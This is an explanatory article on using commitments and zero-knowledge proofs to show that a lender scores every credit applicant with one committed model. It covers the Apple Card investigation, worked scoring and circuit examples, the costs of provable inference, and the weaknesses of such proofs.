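# Proving that a lender applies one committed model to every applicant, and what the proof leaves open

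## Automated lending decisions and the problem of checking a secret model

Many banks and card issuers use software to decide credit applications. A statistical model fitted to the records of past borrowers estimates how likely an applicant is to default, and a set of rules turns that estimate into an approval or refusal, a credit limit and an interest rate. Lenders generally treat the model as a trade secret, so applicants, and for the most part the public, have to trust that the lender scores everyone the same way.

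Cryptography offers a partial remedy. A lender can publish a short string of characters that commits it to one secret model without revealing the model, and can then prove that this model produced each decision. How useful the proof is depends on what happens between receiving an application and answering it.

### From application to notice

In this invented example, a credit card applicant reports an income of $5,000 a month. The lender adds her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories. The file shows debt payments of $1,500 a month, card balances of $2,000 against total limits of $5,000, and one missed payment in the past two years.

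The lender's software first computes features, the numbers that the model takes as inputs. Hers are a debt-to-income ratio of 0.30, a credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use) of 0.40, and a missed-payment count of 1. A simple model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, starting from a constant:

z = −5 + (3 × 0.30) + (2 × 0.40) + (0.6 × 1) = −2.7

A standard formula, the logistic function, converts the sum into a probability of default:

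p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^2.7) ≈ 0.063

Her estimate of 6.3% passes because it is below the lender's cutoff of 8%. The lender then applies fixed rules regardless of the score. For example, it refuses anyone in bankruptcy and gives no new customer a limit above $10,000. A pricing table assigns her the higher of two interest rates because her estimate is above 5%. Finally, the lender sends her a notice with the terms if it approves her, or its reasons if it refuses.

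The decision function is everything in this chain that turns her recorded data into a result: the data preparation, the model, the cutoffs and the fixed rules. The distinction between the decision function and the model matters because the same model would have led to a refusal if the lender had lowered its cutoff to 6% on the morning she applied.

Real decision functions are much larger. Examiners at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US federal regulator for consumer finance, found auto lenders whose scoring models used more than a thousand variables (*Supervisory Highlights*, 2025), too many to work through by hand.

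### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, with Goldman Sachs making the credit decisions. On 7 November, David Heinemeier Hansson, a software entrepreneur, began complaining on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where the law treats most of what spouses acquire as belonging to both. Hansson blamed sex discrimination and objected that a customer service agent couldn't explain the algorithm or the difference in limits. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. "I got 10x the credit limit," he wrote in a tweet reproduced by the trade site PaymentsJournal. Goldman Sachs reviewed both couples' files and within days raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

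New York's bank regulator investigated. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), its staff reviewed several thousand pages of records and written responses from the two companies, met their representatives, and interviewed applicants who had complained. Its statistical unit then ran a regression on the bank's underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints. (A regression of this kind compares outcomes for men and women whose credit characteristics are alike.)

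The Department found no unlawful discrimination. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and investigators found no policy of lower limits for women and no sign that the bank judged the sexes by different standards. For every person who had complained to the Department of discrimination, Goldman Sachs could name the factors behind its decision, such as credit score, indebtedness, income and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances typically had different credit scores. One might be named on the mortgage while the other was not, or hold several cards while the other held one.

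The Department did criticise customer service and transparency. The bank had made new account holders wait six months before they could appeal their terms. According to the Department, federal law requires a lender to explain a denial but not the size of a limit it grants, so a woman who received a card with a very small limit had no legal right to an explanation.

The regression is good evidence on the Department's question, which concerned men and women as groups, but much weaker evidence that one decision function handled every applicant. Suppose that half of 400,000 applicants are women, half of all applicants are approved, and a lender runs 400 of the women through a harsher model that cuts their chance of approval by 30 percentage points. That makes about 120 extra refusals, which lowers the approval rate for women by 0.06 of a percentage point. Chance alone would typically move the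 difference between two groups of that size by about 0.16 of a point, so the extra refusals are too few to distinguish from chance. Nothing suggests that Goldman Sachs did this, but a regression like this one would be poorly suited to detecting it if a lender did.

The investigation also took about 16 months, relied on documents and data supplied by the companies, and used legal powers that applicants don't have.

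According to the Department's account, for some months after the launch Goldman Sachs ran a "second look" programme for applicants with little or no credit history whom it would otherwise have refused. These applicants could let Apple share their record of buying Apple devices, and those approved this way got a limit of at most $2,500. The Department found no violation in the programme, and the bank ended it after concluding that the extra data did not improve accuracy. Two applicants could therefore go through different procedures for a legitimate reason. A useful claim that a lender uses the same model for everyone has to cover the rule that decides which procedure an applicant goes through, as well as the model used in that procedure.

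### What one applicant can see

Suppose the lender scores the invented applicant with a second copy of its model, identical except that the starting constant is −4 instead of −5. Her sum becomes −1.7, her estimated risk is about 15%, and the lender refuses her. The notice lists high debt relative to income, high utilisation and a missed payment. These reasons are accurate, because the harsher copy did weigh all three. But the lender scores another applicant with the same file using the milder copy, and issues a card.

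Neither applicant can detect what happened. They would have to find each other and compare complete files, and in practice the files would differ somewhere, which would give the lender an innocent explanation. That explanation appears to have been true for the Apple Card spouses, but an applicant cannot tell such a case from abuse. This abuse is called model switching, which means using a model other than the committed or audited one for some applicants.

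Lenders could be required to publish their models, but *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains why they resist, and not all of the reasons are self-serving. An underwriting formula is commercial property, and it works partly because applicants do not know it in detail. A lender cannot observe the risk of default directly, so it infers that risk from proxies such as credit history and income. Applicants who knew the weight on each proxy would adjust whichever was easiest to change, and that proxy would then predict their risk less accurately. Checking a published model against real decisions would also require the applicants' financial records, which a lender may have no right to release.

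A lender can disclose some information about its model without revealing all of it. After the complaints, the Apple Card website listed the kinds of data that Goldman Sachs used and advised people to pay more than the minimum on their debts. This helps people who are planning to apply, but it doesn't let past applicants check how the bank handled their applications.

### Procedural regularity

Kroll and colleagues call the missing assurance procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker follows one policy, fixed in advance and applied consistently. They trace the idea to the constitutional principle of due process, under which American courts expect rules to be general and not aimed at individuals. Due process binds governments, but the technical tools they propose would work just as well for a private lender.

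The tools are meant to show three things. The decision-maker used the same policy for every decision, so it did not switch models. It settled and recorded that policy before it knew who the particular subjects would be, so it could not shape a rule around someone it already wanted to refuse. And a reviewer who has the policy and the inputs can rerun any decision and get the same result. Where a policy uses chance, as in the US visa lottery that serves as the main case study, there is a further requirement that no interested party control the random inputs. In lending, the corresponding property is uniformity, which means the lender used the same committed decision function for every applicant.

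Kroll and colleagues think publishing the source code would not establish this. Code is hard to read even for experts, and with machine learning it may reveal only the learning method, since the rule itself comes from the training data. A lender could also publish the learned weights, but that would not answer their more serious objection, which is that however much a lender discloses about a rule, people can still wonder whether it used that rule on them. The invented lender could post the −5 model on its website and still run the −4 model on any applicant it chose. If a lender updates its model often, the published version may also be out of date before anyone has finished studying it.

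Black-box testing, in which an auditor feeds inputs to a system and watches the outputs without seeing the workings, does no better on this point. The auditor can try only finitely many inputs and learns little about the rest, even those that differ only slightly from the ones tried. If each of a thousand variables could take just two values, there would be 2^1000 possible applicants, a number with 302 digits. Testing could miss a special case written for a handful of people indefinitely.

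A system may also behave well only while someone is testing it. Kroll and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which designed engine software to defeat emissions tests. A lender could cheat more simply, by sending the auditor's applications to the approved model and everyone else's to another. The lender's own logs are weak evidence of which model it used, because they are ordinary files that someone with access can rewrite.

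Kroll and colleagues doubt that applicants could police a lender by each checking their own decision. Someone the lender favoured by departing from its rule has no reason to complain, and a property like non-discrimination shows up only across many people. The objection will still apply when lenders use cryptographic proofs, because a proof attached to one decision checks, on its own, only that decision.

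Testing is still useful, and Kroll and colleagues would keep it alongside their own methods. They argue that a system has to be designed to generate evidence of regularity. Two cryptographic tools provide most of that evidence.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short published string that fixes a secret file without revealing it. It is usually compared to a sealed envelope, because the writer cannot change the letter inside and nobody else can read it until she opens it. *Commitment Schemes for Multi-Party Computation* (Ionescu and Olimid, 2025) defines a commitment scheme as three algorithms. Setup produces a public key. Commit takes the key and a message m, and outputs a commitment string and an opening string. Open takes the key and both strings, and returns the message and whether it matches.

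A common construction uses a hash function H, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The commitment is

C = H(m ‖ r)

where r is a random string and ‖ means that one string follows the other. Ionescu and Olimid illustrate the idea with a coin toss between two parties at a distance. One picks a bit, 0 or 1, and sends the hash. The other then picks a bit. The first now opens the commitment, and could not have changed her choice after seeing his. The random string has a job here. If she hashed the bare bit, he could hash 0 and 1 himself and see which one matched.

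The two halves of the envelope comparison have names, and each has a precise version, given here in the form that TU Graz uses in its lecture slides:

- Binding means that the committer cannot later swap the file for another. Precisely, no efficient algorithm can produce one commitment and two openings that reveal different valid messages, except with negligible probability.
- Hiding means that the string reveals nothing about the file. Precisely, an attacker chooses two messages and receives a commitment to one of them, picked at random; no efficient attacker can guess which one with probability more than negligibly above one half.

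"Negligible" here means that the probability shrinks faster than any polynomial rate as the designers increase the scheme's security setting. Binding stops the invented lender from passing off the −4 file as the −5 file it committed to, and hiding keeps the weights from its competitors.

A commitment fixes a file, but it doesn't show that the lender ever used that file. Kroll and colleagues add that a committer might commit to nonsense or later refuse to reveal the contents. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the lender used the committed file, without revealing what the file contains.

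A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. ZKProof (2019), an open initiative to standardise the technology, gives the example of a customer who uses a digitally signed birth certificate to prove that she is at least 18 without disclosing her date of birth. Formally, let x be the public information, w the secret (the "witness"), and R the set of valid pairs (x, w). The prover convinces a verifier that some w forms a valid pair with x. The proof is zero-knowledge if an efficient simulator that never sees w can produce exchanges that no efficient observer can distinguish from real ones. Apart from the truth of the statement, the verifier then learns nothing that he could not have computed himself.

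Soundness is the protection against cheating. In the example, a customer of 17 cannot pass. Precisely, if no valid w exists for x, no efficient prover can get an honest verifier to accept, except with negligible probability. (Theorists call a system with this guarantee an "argument" and keep "proof" for soundness against unlimited computing power; ZKProof uses "proof" for both.)

Soundness covers only the statement being proved, not the accuracy of the data behind it. If an authority signs a certificate with the wrong birth date, a 17-year-old can pass an age check with a sound proof. In Kroll and colleagues' proposal, the lender commits to its policy, an applicant's data and the result, and proves in zero knowledge that the three correspond. That proof would still verify if the data contained a wrong income figure.

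Hash functions have long had official standards in the United States. In a call for submissions from researchers, NIST (2026), the federal standards institute, still lists zero-knowledge proofs among the primitives it has not specified.

### One model, a fair model, a lawful model

Even if a lender proves that it applies one committed decision function to every applicant, Kroll and colleagues write that this procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to their article, goes further and argues that technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code.

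Three terms from fair-lending law and statistics help describe what could still be wrong. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates. If a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points.

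A lender's use of a model raises three separate questions: whether the lender used one model for everyone, whether that model is fair, and whether the lender may lawfully use it.

A lender can apply the same model to every applicant and still produce unfair outcomes. CFPB examiners found credit card lenders whose scoring models contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. For most of the models they reviewed, the examiners could identify alternatives that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully at comparable accuracy.

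Fairness and lawfulness are also separate properties, and a lender can have either without the other. The New York State Department of Financial Services cleared the Apple Card of unlawful discrimination, but warned in the same document that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate inequality because income, assets and credit history reflect past discrimination. A lender could bring its demographic parity gap between men and women to zero by setting a lower approval threshold for one sex, but it would then be using a characteristic that US lenders may not consider. A lender can also break the law in ways unrelated to approval rates, for instance by refusing people without being able to state its actual reasons.

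Uniformity is the narrowest of the three questions, but the other two depend on it. In a draft of their article, Kroll and colleagues (2016) observe that verifying an algorithm's properties is fruitless if nobody can determine that the decision-maker used it. An auditor who certifies the −5 model as fair has established nothing about applicants the lender scored with the −4 model.

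## Binding a lender to one model with a commitment and a proof for each decision

A lender can commit to its model once and then attach a zero-knowledge proof to every decision. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement for an insurance company with a private claims model.

1. The lender chooses a random string r, computes com = Commit(M; r) and publishes com. It keeps M and r secret.
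2. An applicant submits her data, x.
3. The lender computes the result, y = M(x), and returns y together with a proof.
4. The applicant runs a public verification program on com, x, y and the proof. The program accepts or rejects.

The proof covers this statement:

"I know M and r such that com = Commit(M; r) and y = M(x)."

The lender proves that M is the model inside the commitment com and that M gives this result on this data. In the version Luck and colleagues describe, an auditor approves the committed model beforehand and may sign com. The same protocol now exists for chatbots, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and prove that each response came from it.

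M has to stand for the whole decision function, cutoffs and fixed rules included, and not only for the weights.

The applicant must also check for herself that x is the data she submitted, that y is the result in her notice, and that com is the string the lender published for everyone. Only she and the lender need to know x. To let outsiders verify the proof too, the lender can commit to x and y as well, as Kroll and colleagues propose.

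### Why two accepted proofs imply one model

Ordinary soundness isn't enough here. It rules out an accepted proof only when no suitable M and r exist. But there are far more pairs (M, r) than short strings, so a vast number of pairs share the same com, and at least one of them almost certainly produces whatever y the lender wants. The lender has no feasible way to find that pair. Still, proving only that a suitable pair exists doesn't show that the lender used the model it committed to.

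The statement therefore begins with "I know", and the proof system needs a stronger property called knowledge soundness. If the verifier accepts, the prover must hold a valid M and r, except with negligible probability. Cryptographers define "hold" with an extractor, an efficient algorithm that takes the prover's program and random choices and outputs a valid M and r. The extractor is used only in the security argument. An applicant who receives a finished proof can't extract anything from it because they don't have the lender's program.

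Suppose that a lender produces accepted proofs for (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) against the same com. By knowledge soundness, an extractor could recover pairs (M₁, r₁) and (M₂, r₂) with

com = Commit(M₁; r₁) = Commit(M₂; r₂), y₁ = M₁(x₁) and y₂ = M₂(x₂).

If M₁ and M₂ differed, the lender's program and the extractor guaranteed by knowledge soundness would together give an efficient way to open one commitment to two models. Binding rules this out, so M₁ = M₂, and one model produced both results. The argument works for any pair of proofs, so it extends to a million decisions, provided that all the applicants checked against the same com.

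### A worked score

Suppose the secret score is

4 × income band − 3 × debt band + 2 × years employed

and the lender approves anyone with 10 or more. M is then the list (4, −3, 2, 10), and the lender publishes the hash of that list followed by r. Without r, a competitor could find the list by trial, since there are only about 2.8 million candidates (41⁴) if each number lies between −20 and 20.

Ana applies with the data (5, 3, 1). She scores 20 − 9 + 2 = 13, and the lender approves her. Ben applies with (4, 3, 1) and scores 16 − 9 + 2 = 9, which is too low for approval. But the manager is Ben's friend and secretly changes the debt weight from −3 to −2 for him. Ben now scores 16 − 6 + 2 = 12 and gets his card.

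The lender needs an accepted proof for com, (4, 3, 1) and "approve". If it uses the committed list, the commitment check holds but the scoring check fails, because 9 is below 10. If it uses the altered list (4, −2, 2, 10), the scoring check holds, but the commitment check requires a new random string that makes the altered list hash to com, and finding one would break binding. Its only other option is to fabricate a proof without a valid M and r, which knowledge soundness prevents. The lender can still approve Ben without sending him a valid proof, so the scheme works only if someone treats a missing proof as a violation.

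Suppose the manager had used the altered weight for Ana instead. She would have scored 16, and the lender would have approved her with either weight. The lender could then generate her proof from the committed list, and it would verify. The proof shows that her result is the one the committed model gives, whatever software the lender ran. A switch that never changes a result would go undetected, but it does no harm as long as y includes everything the applicant cares about, such as the limit and the rate.

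The lender in this example should also return only decisions, not scores. Ana and Ben differ only by one income band, so if they compared their scores of 13 and 9, they would learn that the income weight is 4. Zero knowledge limits only what the proofs reveal, so a competitor who collects enough results can still narrow down any model.

### Turning a decision function into a circuit

Proof systems work on arithmetic circuits rather than ordinary software. An arithmetic circuit is a fixed list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers modulo a large prime p, so counting starts again from 0 after p − 1. The prover fills in every intermediate value and proves that all the circuit's equations hold. The circuit is public and the weights are secret inputs to it, which limits what a lender can hide. For example, a lender can't hide a special rule about one postcode in a circuit with room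 for only four secret numbers.

Decimals become whole numbers through fixed-point arithmetic. Take the logistic model from the credit card example, and multiply every weight and feature by 100. The debt-to-income ratio of 0.30 becomes 30 and its weight of 3 becomes 300. Each product is then 10,000 times too large, so the starting constant has to grow by the same factor:

−50,000 + (300 × 30) + (200 × 40) + (60 × 100) = −27,000

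The scaled sum of −27,000 corresponds to the original sum of −2.7. Because the estimated risk rises with the sum, the circuit can compare the sum with a threshold instead of computing the exponential. A risk below 8% means a sum below −2.4423, or −24,423 after scaling, so −27,000 passes.

Comparisons take more work because numbers that wrap around modulo p have no natural order. To show that a score s is at least 10, the prover writes s − 10 in binary with, say, eight digits. The circuit checks that each digit b satisfies b × (b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do, and that the digits represent s − 10 in binary. Ana's score of 13 gives 3, which fits in eight digits. Ben's score of 9 gives −1, which equals p − 1 modulo p and is too large for eight binary digits.

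The circle can also turn a failing score into a passing one. With a toy prime of 101, a score of −90 is the same number as 11 and would pass. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving the output of language models, uses a prime near 2³¹, and a single sum inside such a model can reach 2²⁹ or 2³⁰. An equation that holds modulo p but not for ordinary whole numbers would let a prover change the computation and still pass. *Sable* therefore attaches explicit bounds to every equation so that neither side can reach p. A credit model has much smaller sums, but its circuit also needs explicit bounds on every input and weight.

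Decision trees suit circuits well. A tree is a series of tests, such as whether utilisation is below 0.5, and the outcome of each test determines the next until the path reaches a leaf, which holds the result. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy*, began the study of zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning. According to a draft *Paper Review* (2023) of their work, each node holds a feature, a threshold and pointers to two children. The lender hashes the leaves, then computes the hash of every higher node from its contents and its children's hashes. The commitment is the hash of the root together with a random string, so changing any threshold changes the commitment.

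To prove one decision, the lender gives the circuit the path from root to leaf as a secret input, along with the hashes of the neighbouring branches. The circuit checks each comparison on the path, recomputes the hashes up to the root and compares the result with com. For a tree with 1,029 nodes and 23 levels, this takes roughly 23 hashes instead of 1,029. A circuit built for the exact path length is faster but reveals how many comparisons led to the decision. The lender can hide that number by using a circuit built for the tree's full height.

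Many lenders use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. A circuit for them repeats the path check for every tree, adds the leaf values and compares the total with the cutoff. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists finance and risk assessment among the main uses of these models and presents a system for proving both training and individual predictions. *ZKBoost* (2026) deals with proofs of training for XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. Such a proof concerns how the lender obtained its model, but an applicant needs proof that the lender applied it. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) tested the widely used general-purpose toolkit EZKL in *ZK-SR117*, a design for proving fair-lending statistics, and concluded that boosted trees would need custom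 circuit work.

Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications and additions, which circuits handle directly. For the nonlinear functions between the layers, the designer usually publishes a table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that each input-output pair it used appears in the table.

### Identical weights, different answers

A lender can run exactly the weights it committed to and still give two identical applicants different results. Most software stores decimals in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Solberg explains that a large model's result can change with the low-level routine that computes it, the shape of the batch the server processes, and the order in which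 it adds partial sums. An applicant exactly at the cutoff could therefore get a different decision depending on how busy the server is.

Discrepancies in the last digit will rarely change a credit decision, but a mismatch between the deployed software and the circuit can change many more. Suppose the credit card applicant instead has debt payments of $1,927.50 on her income of $5,000, a ratio of 0.3855. The lender's ordinary software computes a sum of −2.4435, just under the limit of −2.4423, and approves her. The fixed-point circuit with two decimals rounds her ratio to 0.39, gets −2.43 and refuses her. The lender then has no valid proof of the approval it sent, even though it acted honestly.

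More decimals would make such cases rarer but would not remove them. The lender can remove them by defining its decision function in whole numbers and issuing that function's results, so that the circuit and the deployed software agree on every applicant. Solberg does this for a language model with 32 billion parameters, and the integer version picks the same next token (a word or part of one) as the usual 16-bit version at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve, the prototype behind Anthropic's announcement, also replaces the model with an integer version, and Solberg reports that its choices differ from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. A scoring formula is small enough to compute with many more digits, so its integer version should differ much less from the original.

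*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the substitution by leaving the provider's floating-point software unchanged and proving that each operation stayed within a rounding rule. In calibration runs on five models, it never rejected an honest result across 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations and 1.96 million rows of other operations. Those runs did not measure how far a dishonest server could push a result within the permitted rounding. Wherever a check accepts a range of values, the lender could choose to approve or refuse an applicant close enough to the cutoff and produce a valid proof either way. An exact integer function is therefore safer for credit decisions.

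### Decisions that use chance

Some lenders deliberately make random choices. A lender might approve one in 20 of the applicants who score 8 or 9, to find out whether they repay. The decision y then depends on a random seed s as well as on the applicant's data x, so y = M(x, s).

If the lender picks the seed after seeing the application, the proof does almost nothing to stop the lender from choosing the result. With Ben's score of 9, the manager needs about 20 attempts on average to find a seed that approves him. The proof then verifies, because the committed model does approve Ben with that seed.

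Fixing the seed in advance helps. The lender can commit to a secret key k along with the model and compute each seed from k and the application number, and the circuit then checks that step too. But a lender that chose k alone knows which application numbers will be lucky, and can hand one to a friend. So it has to share control of the seed. The applicant sends a random number of her own, the lender mixes it with k, and the hash of the two is the seed. This works like the coin toss at a distance, where one side commits before the other chooses. The lender cannot steer the result because it fixed k first, and the applicant cannot steer it because she doesn't know k. The statement to prove becomes

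"I know M, k and r such that com = Commit(M, k; r) and y = M(x, s), where s = H(k ‖ n ‖ application number)",

with n for the applicant's random number. In Sable, too, the seed comes from a number that the client supplies. Solberg notes that FlashProve does not check random sampling at all.

### Checking the commitment inside the proof

The commitment check can require far more computation than the scoring check. The obvious method is to recompute the hash inside the circuit, but standard hash functions such as SHA-256 scramble individual bits, and each bit operation adds equations to the circuit.

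*Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) measured how much checking the commitment adds to proving time for neural networks of several sizes. For a network with 8,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, a proof took 2.9 seconds without the check and about 77 seconds when it included recomputing a SHA-256 hash of the weights. On an image network with 280,000 weights, the SHA-256 check multiplied proving time by about 20, and the larger models ran out of memory. Poseidon, a hash function designed for circuits, multiplied proving time by 3 to 19, and cryptanalysts have studied it much less than SHA-256.

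Artemis replaces the hash with a polynomial commitment. It treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, so the example model becomes

w(X) = 4 − 3X + 2X² + 10X³.

The prover fixes the weights it will use in the circuit before it receives a random number β. The circuit computes w(β) from the weights it used for scoring, and a separate short proof gives the committed polynomial's value at β. The verifier checks that the two values agree. If the lender had scored Ben with the altered weight, the polynomial in the circuit would be 4 − 2X + 2X² + 10X³. It differs from the committed polynomial by X, so the two values would agree only if β were 0, one of p possible values. With a larger model, more values of β could produce a false match, but never more than the number of weights, and p is far larger than that.

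With this method, the commitment check added at most 8% to proving time in proof systems based on pairings (a kind of elliptic-curve operation) and at most 14% in systems that need no secret setup. The smaller overhead matters because prototypes sometimes omit the check. FairProof, a system for proving the fairness of neural networks, and ZK-SR117 both lack a separate commitment to the model.

The check can also leak the model. Each value of w(β) that the prover reveals gives one equation in the weights, so four values would reveal the whole example model. Artemis prevents this by adding a fresh random mask to every value. Lycklama and colleagues found that some earlier systems lacked this mask and did not achieve the secrecy their designers claimed. Sable has no such protection because Solberg built it for models with public weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs against one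 commitment would expose a secret model. FlashProve addresses the leak by renewing the commitment from time to time. A lender may process 20,000 applications in a week, so it needs to know how many proofs a system can safely produce against one commitment.

### Proving time, verification time and proof size

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues needed 250 seconds to prove the accuracy of a single tree on 5,000 records, which is different from proving the result of one application. Arsenis, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Intelligence*, proved the outputs of a forest of 128 trees on 128 inputs with 64 features each in under 54 seconds. The FlashProve figures below, for the largest models, come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

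| Work | What the proof covers | Proving time | Verification | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy of one tree on 5,000 records | 250 s | 15.6 s | 287 KB |
| Arsenis and colleagues | 128 trees on 128 inputs | under 54 s | — | — |
| Lycklama and colleagues | Neural network, 8,000 weights | 3.1 s | 6 ms | 10 KB |
| Lycklama and colleagues | GPT-2 language model, 81 million weights | 71 min | 11 ms | 15 KB |
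| Pogorelec, on FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, 1,024 tokens | about 9 s per request, in batches | 17 s | 18.8 MB |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens; not zero-knowledge | 92.5 s | 19 s | 134.8 MiB |

The rows come from different machines and cover different statements, so they give orders of magnitude and not a ranking. The two rows from Lycklama and colleagues include the Artemis commitment check.

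The forest is the closest match to a lender's model. Averaged over the 128 inputs, its proof takes about 0.42 seconds per applicant. That is around 180 times as long as running the forest alone, but a forest needs very little computation, so a lender with a million applications a year would spend about five days of machine time on proofs. A complete decision function would add data preparation and fixed rules to the circuit, and the time per applicant is this low only when the lender proves many applications together. Neither is a serious obstacle, because the lender can send the decision at once and the proof that evening.

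Proving the decisions of a small neural network is also practical. A network with 1,000 inputs and eight units in its hidden layer has about as many weights as the digit recogniser, whose proof takes three seconds and fits in 10 kilobytes. The number of weights only roughly indicates proving time, which depends more on the number of operations. In the same tests, an image network with 15 million weights took less than half as long to prove as one with 3.5 million. Memory is often the tighter limit, and the GPT-2 proof needed about 600 gigabytes.

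The FlashProve figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model than an ordinary credit file requires, show how quickly the size limit on provable models has risen. Committing to the model takes 39 minutes, and that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Pogorelec puts the overhead at 72 to 94 times a normal run of the model, with the prover on one high-end graphics processor. Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. If proving every decision still costs too much, a lender can prove a random sample instead.

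The applicant's work varies more than the lender's. She can check a 10-kilobyte proof on a phone in an instant. An 18.8-megabyte proof that takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, is a reasonable job for an auditor or a consumer group. Few borrowers would download 135 megabytes to check a refusal.

### What the guarantee depends on

The security argument assumes that the circuit enforces exactly the intended decision function, and one missing equation can break that assumption. If the designer forgot to require that each binary digit be 0 or 1, the lender could represent Ben's −1 as a single digit equal to −1. His score of 9 would then pass as 10 or more, even with the committed weights. Every remaining check would succeed, so the verifier would accept the proof and an applicant could not tell. Someone independent of the lender therefore has to review the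 circuit.

Computer-checked mathematics can remove some of this risk. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, to prove that their protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. Pogorelec reports that the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly, and that people have to read the Lean statements by hand to check. The program that generates FlashProve's proofs has not been verified this way. An error there could block honest proofs or leak the weights, but couldn't make a correct verifier accept a false result.

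Some proof systems also need a trusted setup. In the pairing-based systems that Lycklama and colleagues tested, a commitment is in effect a disguised form of the polynomial's value at a secret point, and anyone who knows the point can cheat. Suppose the point is 2. The example model has the value 4 − 6 + 8 + 80 = 86 there. The list (6, −4, 2, 10) also has the value 6 − 8 + 8 + 80 = 86, so both lists fit the same commitment, but the second gives Ben a score of 24 − 12 + 2 = 14. A lender must therefore never run this setup alone. Usually, many people each contribute randomness in a public ceremony, and the point stays secret as long as at least one of them destroys their share.

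Transparent systems have no such secret, but their proofs may take longer to verify. For GPT-2 with the Artemis check, verification took 11 milliseconds in the pairing-based version and 35 seconds in the transparent one. For the digit recogniser, the times were 6 and 26 milliseconds, so a lender with a small model can avoid the trusted setup with little added verification time.

Most practical proofs also rely on the Fiat–Shamir transform. In an interactive protocol, the verifier sends random challenges, such as β, after the prover has fixed its values, but a lender can't hold a live exchange with everyone who might later want to check a decision. With the transform, the prover computes each challenge itself by hashing everything it has produced so far, so the proof becomes a file that anyone can check at any time. Arsenis and colleagues ran all their benchmarks with the transform applied.

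Security arguments for the transform usually treat the hash function as perfectly random, which no real function is. In 2025 cryptographers showed that this difference can matter for a practical kind of proof system. For any hash function the designers chose, the cryptographers could construct a circuit for which the system accepted a proof of a false result. The attack depended on contrived circuits that computed the hash function internally, so it does not apply to an ordinary scoring circuit. But a lender that writes its own circuit could design it to allow the attack, which is another reason for independent review.

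Every scheme assumes that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve, and that assumption may have to hold for the 30 years a mortgage can run. *NanoZK* (2026) presents a system for language models that avoids a trusted setup but relies on the difficulty of discrete logarithms (recovering an exponent from the result of a certain kind of exponentiation). The paper states that the scheme would not withstand quantum computers. Systems built from hash functions, such as Sable, do not rely on the difficulty of discrete logarithms.

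The consequences of a later break depend on which property fails. If forging becomes possible in 2040, a proof that can be shown to have existed in 2026 is still good evidence, because nobody could have forged it then. A proof that the lender first produces in 2040 is worthless, and so is any claim made then about which model an old commitment contains. A lender can limit this damage by keeping dated copies of its proofs with someone else, and by proving its old decisions again under a new scheme while the old one is still sound. If hiding fails, a competitor who saved the old commitments and proofs could recover old models from them.

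## Cheaper checks by sampling, re-running and secure hardware

A lender with a small scoring model can prove every decision. This may be impractical for a large neural network, or for an old system that nobody wants to rewrite as a circuit. A lender using either of these can instead prove a random sample of its decisions, deposit a sealed copy of the model so that a regulator can re-run decisions later, or run the model on a processor that signs a statement of what it ran. These checks take less work, but they either leave some decisions unchecked or require trust in another party.

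### How OATH works

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes a sampling protocol for a lender, its applicants and an auditor who never sees the model or anyone's data.

In phase 1 the lender certifies its model. It may train any model that produces a score. It then sets a separate cutoff for each of two groups, such as men and women, aiming for equal error rates. This means approving the same share of good borrowers in both groups, and the same share of bad borrowers. The lender commits to the model, the cutoffs and a set of test records, then proves that its demographic parity gap on those records is below a public limit. For each record, the circuit computes the score, looks up the applicant's group and applies that group's cutoff.

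With cutoffs of 10 for men and 8 for women, the lender would refuse a man with Ben's score of 9 and approve a woman with the same score. US lenders could not lawfully use this step for sex or race, but the other two phases work just as well for a lender that commits to one cutoff for everyone.

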